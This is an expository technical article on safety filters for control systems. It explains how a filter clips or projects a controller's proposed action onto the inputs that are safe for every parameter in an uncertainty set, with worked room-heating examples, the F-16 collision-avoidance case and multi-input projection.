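# Safety filters that clip a controller's action to the inputs safe under every parameter in an uncertainty set

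## What a safety filter does

A safety filter sits between a controller and the system it drives. It passes on each action the controller proposes if the action is safe, and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. Engineers have put such filters on aircraft, cars, spacecraft and walking robots. They also use them with controllers learned from data, which are hard to check in advance. Several fields invented the idea independently, so it has many names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "run time assurance" and lists "active safety", "sandboxing" and "conflict resolution" among the others.

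A filter usually needs a model of the system to tell safe actions from unsafe ones, and the model is never exact. One way to handle this error is to set a range that must contain the unknown quantities and allow only actions that are safe for every value in it. When the action is a single number, the allowed actions form an interval, and the filter moves any action outside it to the nearest endpoint.

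### A room that must stay within a band

Suppose a room should be at 21 °C and must stay between 19 and 23 °C. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, mention room temperature as a real problem that one number can describe. That number, the state x, is the temperature minus 21, and the constraint is that x stays between −2 and 2. The input, u, is the heat in kilowatts that the equipment adds or removes over the next hour, on top of whatever holds the room at 21. The disturbance, w, covers everything else that changes the temperature, such as sunshine, an open window or a dozen guests. The nominal controller is whatever proposes u, such as a simple rule or a program trained to cut the electricity bill.

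The model for the temperature one hour later, x', is

x' = a x + b u + w.

The number a is the share of a deviation that remains after an hour. If a is 0.9, a room that is one degree too warm will still be 0.9 degrees too warm an hour later, other things being equal. The number b is the warming that one kilowatt produces, for example half a degree.

The installer does not know how well the walls hold heat (a) or how well the radiator delivers it (b), so they cannot tell exactly what temperature a given heating power will produce. They may know that a is between 0.8 and 1.0 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6. The uncertainty set consists of all pairs (a, b) in those ranges. An input is admissible if it satisfies the constraint for every pair in the set, and the admissible inputs at the current temperature form the admissible interval.

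A learner needs some prior range for a and b. Schiffer and Janson point out that a learner that knows nothing about them cannot guarantee that any action is safe. If the room is even slightly off 21 °C, some value of a is large enough to push the temperature out of the band, whatever the heater does.

### Allowing for noise

The constraint applies to the next temperature, x', which is unknown when u is chosen because w has not occurred yet. If w averages zero, the expected next temperature is a x + b u, the only part of x' that the input can change. The filter therefore has to turn a limit on x' into a limit on a x + b u.

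With bounded noise this is simple. Suppose w never exceeds w̄ in either direction. Then x' lies within w̄ of its expected value, and it stays between limits L and U for every possible disturbance exactly when

L + w̄ ≤ a x + b u ≤ U − w̄.

Each limit moves inward by w̄. If the disturbance can shift the room's temperature by up to half a degree, the expected deviation must stay between −1.5 and 1.5 degrees. If it can shift the temperature by more than two degrees, nothing remains of a four-degree band, and no filter can guarantee that the temperature stays within the original limits.

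Say the room is at 22 °C, so x is 1, and the controller proposes one extra kilowatt because electricity is cheap this hour. With the middle values, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the expected deviation is 1.4, which is fine. But the uncertainty set also includes a = 1.0 and b = 0.6, which give 1.6. With an unlucky extra half degree, the room reaches 23.1 °C, so one kilowatt is not admissible. The filter clips the proposal to about 0.83 kilowatts, the most that is safe for every pair in the set. An hour in which the filter changes the proposed action is called an intervention.

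Unbounded noise is harder to handle. If the noise is normally distributed, every choice of u leaves some chance that the next temperature falls outside the band. Schiffer and Janson therefore accept a small probability δ of leaving the band at any time during a run of T steps. They allow each of the two limits a failure probability of δ/(2T) at each step and tighten the limits by the matching quantiles of the noise. The probability of leaving the band during the run is then at most δ.

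If the noise in the room has a standard deviation of a quarter of a degree, and we allow a 1% risk over 1,000 hours (about six weeks), each limit moves inward by 1.1 degrees. For the same risk over 100,000 hours (more than eleven years), it moves inward by 1.33 degrees. The shift grows slowly with the length of the guarantee, at least for noise with tails this thin.

Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) note in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that under unbounded noise the state will leave the safe set in finite time with probability 1, so a guarantee can only cover a finite number of steps. They show that if each step is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, then H steps in a row are safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. With a risk of 0.1% per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is about 37%.

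In a second paper with the same main title, Schiffer and Janson (2025) define safety as keeping a x + b u within limits. This definition covers both kinds of noise, and the user chooses how far inside the real limits these limits are set.

Whether a probabilistic guarantee is good enough depends on the stakes. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, find such a guarantee appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where rare failures may be acceptable. They are more wary of relying on one for self-driving cars, because many of the events a car must handle well are extreme and therefore unlikely, and a statistical assessment can miss them.

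### A fallback, a monitor and a rule for intervening

Checking one step ahead is sometimes not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed yet, so it violates no constraint, but braking cannot prevent a crash. A filter therefore has to keep the system inside a control invariant set, a smaller set of states from each of which some permitted input can keep the system in the set. In the room example, the temperature band itself can be this set. At 23 °C, removing 1.25 kilowatts brings the expected temperature back within the tightened limits for every pair in the uncertainty set, and adding the same amount of heat does so at 19 °C, so equipment with that much heating and cooling power can always keep the room in the band.

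Hsu and colleagues use this idea to bring very different filters under one description. In their account every filter has three parts:

- a fallback controller, which can keep the system safe from some set of states;
- a monitor, which checks the proposed action;
- an intervention scheme, which determines what happens when the check fails.

An action passes the monitor only if the system has not already failed and, for every disturbance within the bound, the fallback can keep the system safe from the next state onward. Whenever the fallback's own action would pass, the intervention scheme must output an action that passes.

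A general theorem follows from these definitions. If the fallback's action passes the check at the start, the filtered system stays safe at all later times, whatever the nominal controller. This is because each action the filter lets through leaves the system in a state where the fallback still works, so a safe action is always available. The filter only has to keep the fallback available and may never use it.

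The clipping filter fits this description. The monitor checks whether a x + b u stays within the tightened limits for all pairs (a, b). When the check fails, the intervention scheme picks the nearest endpoint of the interval of admissible inputs. The fallback can be any rule that always chooses an admissible input, such as a thermostat that removes 1.25 kilowatts when the room is above 21 °C and adds 1.25 kilowatts when it is below.

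### Switching and adjusting

Filters differ most visibly in how they intervene. Some switch entirely to the fallback when the check fails, which engineers call the Simplex architecture. Others change the proposed action as little as possible. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a safety filter this way, as a map that leaves an input unchanged when it can certify that input and otherwise makes the smallest change necessary. In the room at 22 °C, a switching filter with the thermostat as its fallback would change the proposed +1 kilowatt to −1.25, while clipping changes it to +0.83.

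The best-known switching filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, has a human pilot as its nominal controller. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The system then took over, rolled the aircraft to wings level, and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force had begun installing the system less than two years earlier.

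The fallback is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. The designers could verify it beforehand, and pilots already knew it from training. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began now and compares it with a map of the terrain plus a safety margin. When the path meets the terrain or enters the margin, the system starts the manoeuvre and keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

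Much of the design work on the collision avoidance system went into keeping it from interfering with the pilot. The requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to acceptance. One pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how late a recovery must start to avoid interfering, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly toward the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

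Switching suits this job because the emergency is rare and a violent manoeuvre is the right response. It works less well for the room, where a controller that keeps pushing toward the limit would repeatedly trigger the fallback and regain control. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. One remedy is to hold the fallback for a while, as the F-16 system does. Another is to adjust the action instead of switching, which gives smoother behaviour but generally takes more computation because the filter must solve a small optimisation problem at every step. Many such filters get their limits from a control barrier function, which restricts how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set.

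With a single input, the filter returns the proposed value if it is safe and the nearest endpoint of the safe interval otherwise, so there is almost nothing to solve. Fikri (2026) uses this simplification in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, which derives an exact safe interval for the one input of a two-wheeled balancing robot.

### Why the filter stays separate

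The argument for a separate filter, rather than safety limits built into the controller, is that the guarantee then depends on the filter and its model, whatever the nominal controller is. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the filter gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat the check when the controller changes. One of their examples is the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders upload code to drive its robots. Verifying every submission would be impractical, so the laboratory treats the code as a black box and filters its commands to keep the robots from colliding.

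In principle, separating the safety filter from the controller doesn't reduce performance either. Hsu and colleagues show that with an ideal filter, which blocks only actions that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set, a controller designed without regard to safety can still achieve the best performance the safety requirement allows. But almost nobody can compute this filter, because the general numerical method works for at most about six continuous state variables. Real filters therefore use smaller safe sets and block some actions that would have been safe.

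The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. Hobbs and colleagues write that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. An uncertainty set makes this less likely because the filter no longer depends on one exact pair (a, b), but the true pair still has to lie inside the set.

The guarantee also does not cover anything the designer left out of the constraint. Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, put a filter behind a learned heating controller and tested it in a simulation based on data from a real apartment. Their filter enforces a limit on energy use during periods set by the grid operator, but not the comfortable temperature range. The system met every request from the operator, but the temperature strayed outside the comfort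 range slightly more than without the filter. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) finds that extra conditions are needed to keep a system's full state bounded under a filter, including internal parts that the safety constraint does not mention.

A filter also adds cost, components that may fail and, where security is a concern, another target for attackers. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

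## Computing the admissible interval and clipping to it

In the room at 22 °C, the controller proposed one extra kilowatt and the filter cut it to 0.83 kW. The filter finds this value with a short calculation that it repeats every hour. The same calculation works for any linear system with one state and one input.

### The two limits

Schiffer and Janson describe the uncertainty set with an estimate â of a, an estimate b̂ of b, and a bound ε on the error in each. The true a lies between â − ε and â + ε, and the true b between b̂ − ε and b̂ + ε. Plotted with a and b as the axes, the set is a square centred on the estimate. For the room, â is 0.9, b̂ is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. In practice ε has to come from data or knowledge of the equipment, but the filter uses only its value.

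Let D_L and D_U be the lower and upper limits on the expected next state, a x + b u, after tightening for noise. In the room they are −1.5 and 1.5 degrees. Schiffer and Janson turn them into two limits on the input:

- the upper limit, u_U, is the largest u for which a x + b u ≤ D_U for every pair (a, b) in the box;
- the lower limit, u_L, is the smallest u for which a x + b u ≥ D_L for every pair (a, b) in the box.

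When the nominal controller proposes u, the filter outputs

max(min(u, u_U), u_L).

The inner part lowers a proposal that is above the upper limit, and the outer part raises one that is below the lower limit. Schiffer and Janson call this censoring the control.

The output is safe if the true pair is in the box and b is positive. The input u_U keeps the next state at or below D_U for every pair in the box, including the true one. Any smaller input leads to a lower next state, so it also stays below D_U. By the same reasoning, u_L and every larger input keep the next state at or above D_L. An input between u_L and u_U therefore meets both constraints.

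Clipping only works if u_L is no larger than u_U. Otherwise no input is admissible, but the formula still returns u_L. Fikri writes the same rule in the opposite order, min(u_U, max(u_L, u)), which would return u_U in that case. A program therefore has to compare the two limits before clipping.

### Why there are no gaps

So far we have assumed that the admissible inputs form an interval. They do, and the reason is simple.

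For a single pair (a, b) with b > 0, the upper constraint allows the half-line of inputs up to (D_U − a x)/b. If b < 0, it allows the half-line from that value upward. If b = 0, the input has no effect, and the constraint allows either every input or none. The lower constraint works the same way with the directions reversed.

An input is admissible if it belongs to all of these sets for every pair in the uncertainty set. If two inputs are admissible, each half-line contains both of them and everything between them, so every input between them is also admissible. The admissible inputs therefore form an interval, which may be empty.

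This argument holds for any uncertainty set, whether it is a box, an ellipse or just three models that different engineers fitted to the same data. The filter can reduce even a complicated set to two numbers at each state.

### A formula for the box

The definition of u_U mentions every pair in the box, and there are infinitely many. Fortunately only the worst one matters. Raising or lowering a by ε can add at most ε|x| to the expected next state, and changing b by ε can add at most ε|u|. Because a and b vary independently within the box, both can happen at once. The largest expected next state is therefore

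â x + b̂ u + ε|x| + ε|u|.

This must not exceed D_U. Moving everything that does not involve u to the right-hand side gives

b̂ u + ε|u| ≤ r, where r = D_U − â x − ε|x|.

The number r is how far the system would stay below the upper limit, in the worst case, if the input were zero. If r is negative, a zero input might break the constraint.

Assume that b̂ is larger than ε, so that every b in the box is positive. Then the left-hand side rises steadily with u. Its slope is b̂ + ε when u is positive and b̂ − ε when u is negative. The upper limit is the point at which it reaches r:

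- u_U = r/(b̂ + ε) if r ≥ 0;
- u_U = r/(b̂ − ε) if r < 0.

The lower limit is the mirror image. The smallest expected next state is â x + b̂ u − ε|x| − ε|u|, and it must be at least D_L. With l = D_L − â x + ε|x|, the condition becomes b̂ u − ε|u| ≥ l, and its solution is

- u_L = l/(b̂ + ε) if l ≤ 0;
- u_L = l/(b̂ − ε) if l > 0.

The box can have different error bounds for a and b. The bound for a goes into r and l, and the bound for b goes into the denominators.

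When ε = 0, the formulas reduce to (D_U − â x)/b̂ and (D_L − â x)/b̂, the limits for a system whose parameters are known exactly. Schiffer and Janson call a linear controller clipped to these limits a truncated linear controller, and use the best such controller as the benchmark for their learning algorithm.

### Why the worst case moves

The formula for u_U has two cases because the most dangerous value of b depends on the input, as the room example shows.

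At 22 °C, x is 1 and r is 1.5 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.5. Because r is positive, the controller may add heat. The radiator could deliver more than expected, so the filter uses the largest possible b, 0.6, and the upper limit is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 kilowatts. At 23 °C, x is 2 and r is 1.5 − 1.8 − 0.2 = −0.5, so the equipment must remove heat. It could remove less than expected, so the filter uses the smallest possible b, 0.4, and the upper limit is −0.5/0.4 = −1.25 kilowatts.

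The worst value of a also depends on the state. For the upper limit, it is the largest a when the room is above 21 °C, because more of the excess heat remains after an hour, and the smallest a when the room is below 21 °C, because the room then warms back toward 21 °C fastest. For the lower limit, the worst a is at the other end of its range in each case. The worst b for the lower limit is the largest b if that limit is negative, because the danger is then that the equipment removes too much heat, and the smallest b if the limit is positive.

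The worst b depends on the sign of u, but the filter needs the worst b to find u. The sign of r resolves this circularity because the upper limit on u has the same sign as r.

For a and b alone, checking a sign identifies the worst-case corner, but with more unknown parameters, finding it takes more work. Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, study boxes with any number of parameters. A filter could impose the constraint at every corner, since the worst case of a linear expression over a box is always at a corner, but a box in n dimensions has 2^n corners, which is more than a million for 20 parameters. Their filter instead uses the 2n bounds that define the box. It adds variables to the optimisation problem, taken from the dual of the worst-case problem (a second linear problem with the same optimal value). They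 write that the dual variable "automatically selects the worst-case corner".

Cohen and colleagues also observe that uncertainty about how the input acts is often harder to handle than uncertainty about how the system moves without it. In the scalar formula, this difficulty comes from the term ε|u|. If b were known exactly, that term would disappear, and the uncertainty about a would only move both limits inward by ε|x|/b. Fikri's filter for the balancing robot is closer to this simpler case, because its guarantees do not in general cover errors in the matrix that describes how the input acts.

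### A worked example

Suppose â and b̂ are both 1, ε is 0.1, and the expected next state must stay between −1 and 1. A disturbance has just pushed the state to 2. The nominal controller is u = −0.618x, which is optimal for an unconstrained system with a = b = 1 and a cost of x² + u² at each step. This is a certainty-equivalent controller because its design treats the estimates as exact. At x = 2, it gives u = −1.236.

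The filter first computes r = 1 − 2 − 0.2 = −1.2. This is negative, so the upper limit is −1.2/0.9 = −1.333. It then computes l = −1 − 2 + 0.2 = −2.8, which is also negative, so the lower limit is −2.8/1.1 = −2.545. The admissible interval is [−2.545, −1.333]. The proposed action of −1.236 is above the upper limit, so the filter clips it to −1.333.

For each corner of the box, the table below gives the inputs that would be safe if that corner were the true system. The last row gives the inputs that would be safe if the estimate were exact.

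| a | b | Safe inputs at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −3.111 to −0.889 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | −2.545 to −0.727 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | −3.556 to −1.333 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | −2.909 to −1.091 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −3.000 to −1.000 |

The admissible interval is the overlap of the intervals in the first four rows. The corner with a large a and a weak input sets the upper end, because the state is hard to bring back there. The opposite corner, with a small a and a strong input, sets the lower end, because the state returns easily and the input could push it past −1.

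The proposed input of −1.236 is safe for the estimate and for three of the four corners. Under the estimate, the next state would be 0.764, which is within the limit of 1. But if the true system were a = 1.1 and b = 0.9, the next state would be 2.2 − 1.112 = 1.088, which exceeds the limit. With the clipped input, the next state for that system is exactly 1. A filter that clipped to the interval for the estimate alone, [−3, −1], would have left the proposed input unchanged.

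The same problem occurs at other states. With this nominal controller, the filter that accounts for the whole box starts to intervene when the state rises above 1.84, while a filter that uses only the estimate doesn't intervene until 2.62. At that state, if the true parameters are at the bad corner of the box, the expected next state is 1.42, which exceeds the limit of 1.

Guarding against every parameter in the uncertainty set narrows the admissible interval. At x = 2 it is 1.21 wide, compared with 2 if the parameters were known. If the estimate is right, the filter has made the controller push harder than it needed to.

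### How much clipping changes the action

Clipping gives the unique admissible input closest to the proposal u. Suppose u is above u_U, and let v be any admissible input. Since v is at most u_U, the change from u to v is at least u − u_U, with equality only when v = u_U. The same argument works when u is below the interval, and when u is inside it, no change is needed. Fikri proves the same result by writing the filter as an optimisation problem with a quadratic penalty on the change and showing that clipping is its only solution.

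With one input, the way the designer measures the size of a change makes little difference. If the proposal is too high, every admissible input lies below it, and u_U is the closest by any measure that grows as the input moves away from the proposal. So if the proposal minimises a convex cost for the current step, the clipped input has the lowest cost among admissible inputs.

Neither fact implies that clipping is the best policy over a long run, because a controller that accounts for the limits might act earlier to avoid reaching them. Schiffer and Janson note that with state constraints, the optimal controller has no closed form even for a known system.

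Clipping also never increases the difference between two proposals at the same state. Suppose one controller proposes u and another proposes a larger number v. The amount the filter subtracts from a proposal is negative below the interval, where the filter raises the input, zero inside the interval, and positive above it. This amount never falls as the proposal rises, so the filter subtracts at least as much from v as from u, and the gap between them can't grow. Their order can't reverse either. If a learned controller's output jitters at a fixed state, the filter will not amplify the jitter and may remove it altogether. At x = 2 in the example, proposals of −1.236 and −1.0 both become −1.333.

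Between two different states, however, the interval itself changes. In the example, each extra unit of x lowers the nominal action by 0.618 but lowers the upper limit by 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. So once the filter is active, the combined system reacts to a larger disturbance about twice as strongly as the nominal controller would, though still without jumps. For the similar interval in Fikri's work, the endpoints change continuously with the state as long as the input's coefficient never reaches zero.

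The formula also shows how far the filter can move a reasonable proposal. Let e be the upper limit for the estimate alone, (D_U − â x)/b̂. Some rearranging gives

e − u_U = ε(|x| + |u_U|)/b̂.

In the example this is 0.1 × (2 + 1.333) = 0.333, the distance from −1 to −1.333. A proposal that is safe for the estimate but too high for the box lies between u_U and e, so clipping changes it by at most this distance. Halving ε roughly halves this maximum change. Schiffer and Janson prove a similar result for their algorithm, in which each intervention changes the action by at most an amount proportional to ε, up to factors that grow logarithmically with the length of the run. They use it to bound how much the interventions worsen the learner's performance.

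The loss can be larger when measured against the true system, because the true pair and the worst pair in the box may differ from the estimate by ε in opposite directions. The expected next state can then fall short of its limit by as much as 2ε(|x| + |u_U|). In the example, if the true pair is a = 0.9 and b = 1.1, the clipped input gives an expected next state of 0.333, although the limit is 1.

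### An ellipse instead of a box

Estimates from data usually come with an ellipse rather than a box. The ellipse is narrower than the box around it, and it can be tilted, which happens when the errors in a and b tend to go together. Let s_a and s_b be the largest possible errors in a and b within the ellipse, and let ρ, a number between −1 and 1, describe the tilt. The largest expected next state over the ellipse is then

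â x + b̂ u + √(s_a² x² + 2ρ s_a s_b x u + s_b² u²).

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the inner product of two vectors when one of them has limited length. Fikri uses the same step for disturbances whose total size has a known bound.

The upper limit is the largest u for which this expression stays at or below D_U. To find it, we set the square root equal to D_U − â x − b̂ u, square both sides, and solve the quadratic for u. Squaring can introduce a false solution, so we keep the solution for which D_U − â x − b̂ u is not negative. The formula requires b̂ to be larger than s_b, which again means that every b in the set is positive.

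In the worked example, replacing the box with the largest circle that fits inside it (s_a = s_b = 0.1 and ρ = 0) moves the upper limit from −1.333 to −1.235, so the proposal of −1.236 now falls just within the limit. The circle excludes the corner at a = 1.1 and b = 0.9, where both errors are at their worst.

A tilt can help further. With ρ = 0.8 and the same maximum errors, the upper limit becomes −1.129. One would expect a tilt in this direction when the data come from a controller that always pushes the state back toward zero. For such a controller, x and u have opposite signs, so if a and b are both too high, the errors partly cancel in a x + b u and are hard to detect. If one is too high and the other too low, the errors add up and are easy to detect, so the data are most effective at ruling out the corner that sets the box-based filter's limit.

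Schiffer and Janson nevertheless use a box. Their formula for ε gives the larger of the two maximum errors in such an ellipse, so their box is the smallest square, centred on the estimate, that contains the whole ellipse. The square is easier to work with, but it includes pairs that the data effectively rule out, so the filter intervenes more often than the data require.

With more than one input or state, solving a quadratic equation in one unknown is no longer enough to find the safe inputs. Cohen and colleagues describe a popular approach that puts cone-shaped constraints on the input. These constraints generally take more computation than the linear ones in their own filter. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) uses the S-lemma, a theorem about when one quadratic inequality implies another, to turn a filter problem that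 has a constraint for every possible parameter value into an equivalent problem with finitely many constraints.

### When the sign of b is unknown

All of these formulas assume that b is positive throughout the uncertainty set. If b is known to be negative, the designer can make it positive by reversing the sign of the input. If the set contains both positive and negative values of b, reversing the sign doesn't help and the formulas don't apply.

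Suppose the room has a heat pump whose control wire may be reversed. A positive command could then heat or cool the room, so b is either 0.5 or −0.5, while a is still between 0.8 and 1.0. At 23 °C, the expected deviation with no input could be as high as 2 degrees, above the tightened limit of 1.5. To meet the limit, the command must be −1 kilowatt or lower if b is 0.5, and +1 kilowatt or higher if b is −0.5. No command satisfies both conditions, and zero satisfies neither.

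The same thing happens with any box in which b can be positive or negative. In such a box ε is larger than |b̂|, so b̂ u + ε|u| is never negative. The upper constraint requires b̂ u + ε|u| ≤ r, so no input satisfies it once r is negative. A negative r means that doing nothing might break the constraint, and any other input might make the violation worse. A stronger actuator doesn't help, because a larger input also does more harm if b has the wrong sign.

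A box that only touches zero causes the same problem. If b might be zero, the input might have no effect, so the filter again finds no admissible input once the state needs correcting.

*Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021) generalizes the requirement that b̂ exceed ε to filters whose model is a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown function and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A larger input has a larger intended effect, but it also makes the prediction more uncertain. The paper shows that a safe input exists if, in some direction, the effect grows sufficiently faster than the uncertainty. A filter can check this by computing a single number before solving for the input. With one input and a box-shaped uncertainty set, each unit of input adds b̂ to the effect and ε to the uncertainty, so the check only compares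 b̂ with ε.

The filter can allow a wider range of commands when the temperature doesn't need correcting. At 22 °C, the expected deviation with no input is at most 1 degree, and the filter can allow any command between −1 and +1 kilowatt, whether or not the wiring is reversed. This range is wide enough to test the wiring. If the controller sends a command of +1 kilowatt and the disturbance is at most half a degree, the room will be between 21.8 and 23 °C an hour later if the wiring is correct, and between 20.8 and 22 °C if it is reversed. A temperature above 22 °C therefore shows that the wiring is correct, and one below 21.8 °C shows that it is reversed, but a temperature between the two is consistent with either. At 22.5 °C the only admissible command is zero, so the controller can no longer run this test safely.

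Many methods avoid the problem by assumption. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) treats systems with several inputs of unknown strength, but it requires known bounds on each strength, with the lower bound above zero. This assumption is usually reasonable for equipment, since engineers tend to know which way a valve or a motor turns.

Schiffer and Janson also assume that b is positive, but they say this is only to simplify the proofs and that the same results hold for any nonzero b. Their claim is compatible with the argument above because they also assume that the learner starts with a controller that keeps the true system safe. The learner uses this controller during a warm-up period, adding a small random push, up or down, to each action and using the responses to estimate b. In a long enough run, ε is smaller than the size of b̂ by the end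 of the warm-up, so the learner knows the sign of b before it has to rely on the filter.

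## Several inputs, several constraints and continuous time

With one input, the safe inputs form an interval, and the filter clips the proposed input to it. Most machines have several inputs and several limits, so their safe inputs form a region. The filter then projects an unsafe proposal onto that region by moving it to the nearest safe point. Clipping is the one-dimensional case of this projection.

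### From an interval to a half-space

Suppose two rooms share a wall, and each has its own heating and cooling equipment. The state x is now a pair of deviations from 21 °C, and the input u is a pair of powers in kilowatts. The model becomes

x' = A x + B u,

where A and B are matrices. A safety constraint has the form cᵀx' ≤ d, where the vector c picks out the quantity to limit. For the upper limit in room 1, c is (1, 0) and d is 1.5 degrees, the limit after tightening for noise. A lower limit has the same form with the signs reversed.

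At a given state, the constraint becomes

cᵀB u ≤ d − cᵀA x.

The right-hand side is a number the filter can compute. With two inputs, the allowed inputs lie on one side of a straight line, and with three, they lie on one side of a plane. In any number of dimensions, such a region is called a half-space.

Suppose that after an hour each room keeps 0.8 of its own temperature deviation and gains 0.1 of its neighbour's. A kilowatt of heating in one room warms that room by 0.5 degrees and the other by 0.1. If both rooms are at 22 °C, the constraint on room 1 is 0.5u₁ + 0.1u₂ ≤ 0.6.

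Now suppose only A is uncertain. A common approach is to bound the norm of the error matrix by ε, so the matrix never makes a vector longer than ε times its original length. The error can then add at most ε‖c‖‖x‖ to cᵀx'. This amount does not depend on u, so the edge of the half-space moves inward without turning.

If B is uncertain too, the error matrix acts on x and u together. With a norm bound on the error in [A B], the constraint is

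cᵀÂx + cᵀB̂u + ε‖c‖‖(x, u)‖ ≤ d.

The input now appears inside a norm, so the edge of the safe region is curved. The constraint is called a second-order cone constraint because the points (z, t) with ‖z‖ ≤ t form a cone. With one state and one input, it is the constraint for the circular uncertainty set in the previous section.

With ε = 0.1, the most heat that the filter can allow in room 1 depends on the second room's equipment as follows.

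| Uncertainty | Limit on u₁ if u₂ = 0 | Limit on u₁ if u₂ = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 kW | 2.00 kW |
| A only | 0.92 kW | 1.72 kW |
| A and B | 0.87 kW | 1.12 kW |

Uncertainty in A lowers the limit by 0.28 kilowatts in both columns. Uncertainty in B lowers it much more when the second room's equipment is running hard, because the effect of an error in B grows with the inputs. The norm bound includes the possibility that cooling room 2 has no effect on room 1, so the filter cannot allow more than 1.2 kilowatts in room 1, however much room 2 is cooled.

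Both worst-case terms are exact for a norm bound. If z is the combined vector (x, u), the matrix ε c zᵀ/(‖c‖‖z‖) has norm ε and adds exactly ε‖c‖‖z‖ to the constraint, so no smaller margin would be safe. This remains true with several constraints, because an admissible input has to satisfy each of them for every possible error. The norm bound itself can be conservative, because it may include errors that an engineer could rule out.

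When the safe inputs form a single half-space, a short formula gives the clipped action. Several half-spaces require a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints. Cone constraints require a second-order cone program, which is also convex. Long, Dhiman and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints*, timed both programs on a desktop processor while a simulated robot followed a path. The quadratic program took 8.6 milliseconds per step and the robust cone program took 12.2. These times are short enough for a slow ground robot but too long for a controller that updates 1,000 times a second, which has one millisecond per step.

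### Why clipping each input is not projection

For a single half-space nᵀu ≤ r, the projection has a closed form. If the proposal satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the output is

u − ((nᵀu − r)/‖n‖²) n.

The bracket is the size of the violation divided by the squared length of n. The filter moves the proposal at right angles to the edge, just far enough to reach it.

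The constraint u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 could be a limit on the total power of two heaters. If the controller proposes (1, 1), the violation is 1. Since n is (1, 1) and ‖n‖² is 2, the filter subtracts 0.5 from each input. The table compares this result with some ways of clipping the inputs separately.

| Method | Output | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Clip each input to the range 0 to 1 | (1, 1), unsafe | 0 |
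| Clip each input as if the other kept its proposed value | (0, 0) | 1.41 |
| Clip the first input, then check the second | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Project | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |

Clipping both inputs to at most 0.5 would also give (0.5, 0.5) for this proposal, but it would change (0.9, 0.1), which is already safe, to (0.5, 0.1). Because the constraint limits the sum of the inputs, no pair of separate ranges can describe the safe region.

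How the designer measures the size of a change matters when there are several inputs, though it matters little when there is only one. If the squared distance weights a change to the second heater four times as heavily as a change to the first, the nearest safe input becomes (0.2, 0.8), because the filter makes most of the correction to the first heater's input.

Limits on the individual actuators complicate the calculation. If the first heater can't go below 0.7, it can supply only 0.3 of the correction and the second has to supply the other 0.7, which gives (0.7, 0.3). In general, the filter spreads the correction over the free inputs, fixes any that hit a limit, and repeats with what remains. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove that this gives the exact answer for one linear safety constraint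 if the proposal starts within the actuator limits. The procedure needs at most as many passes as there are inputs, because an input fixed at its limit never has to be released.

Autenrieb and colleagues warn that clipping a proposal to the actuator limits before correcting it for safety can give a different answer from applying all the limits at once. Suppose each heater can deliver between 0 and 1, and the controller proposes (3, 1). The nearest input that meets all the limits is (1, 0). Clipping first gives (1, 1), which the safety correction then changes to (0.5, 0.5). The results differ because clipping first discards the fact that the controller proposed a much larger input for the first heater than for the second.

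For this case they give another exact algorithm, in which the number of operations grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. They also deal with rounding errors, which can make an input appear to satisfy the constraint when it narrowly violates it. Their procedure computes a guaranteed lower bound on the remaining margin and accepts the input only if that bound is not negative.

### Several constraints at once

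With several half-spaces, a natural shortcut is to find the constraints that the proposal violates and move to the point where they all hold with equality. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) shows when this point is the true projection. The shortcut can fail in two ways, and a small change to the heater example can produce either one.

Suppose the filter must also keep u₁ at 0.7 or more. The proposal (1, 1) violates only the limit on the sum, and correcting for that gives (0.5, 0.5), which violates the new constraint. If u₁ must instead be at most 0.9, the proposal violates both constraints, and enforcing both with equality gives (0.9, 0.1). This is safe, but (0.5, 0.5) is also safe and closer to the proposal.

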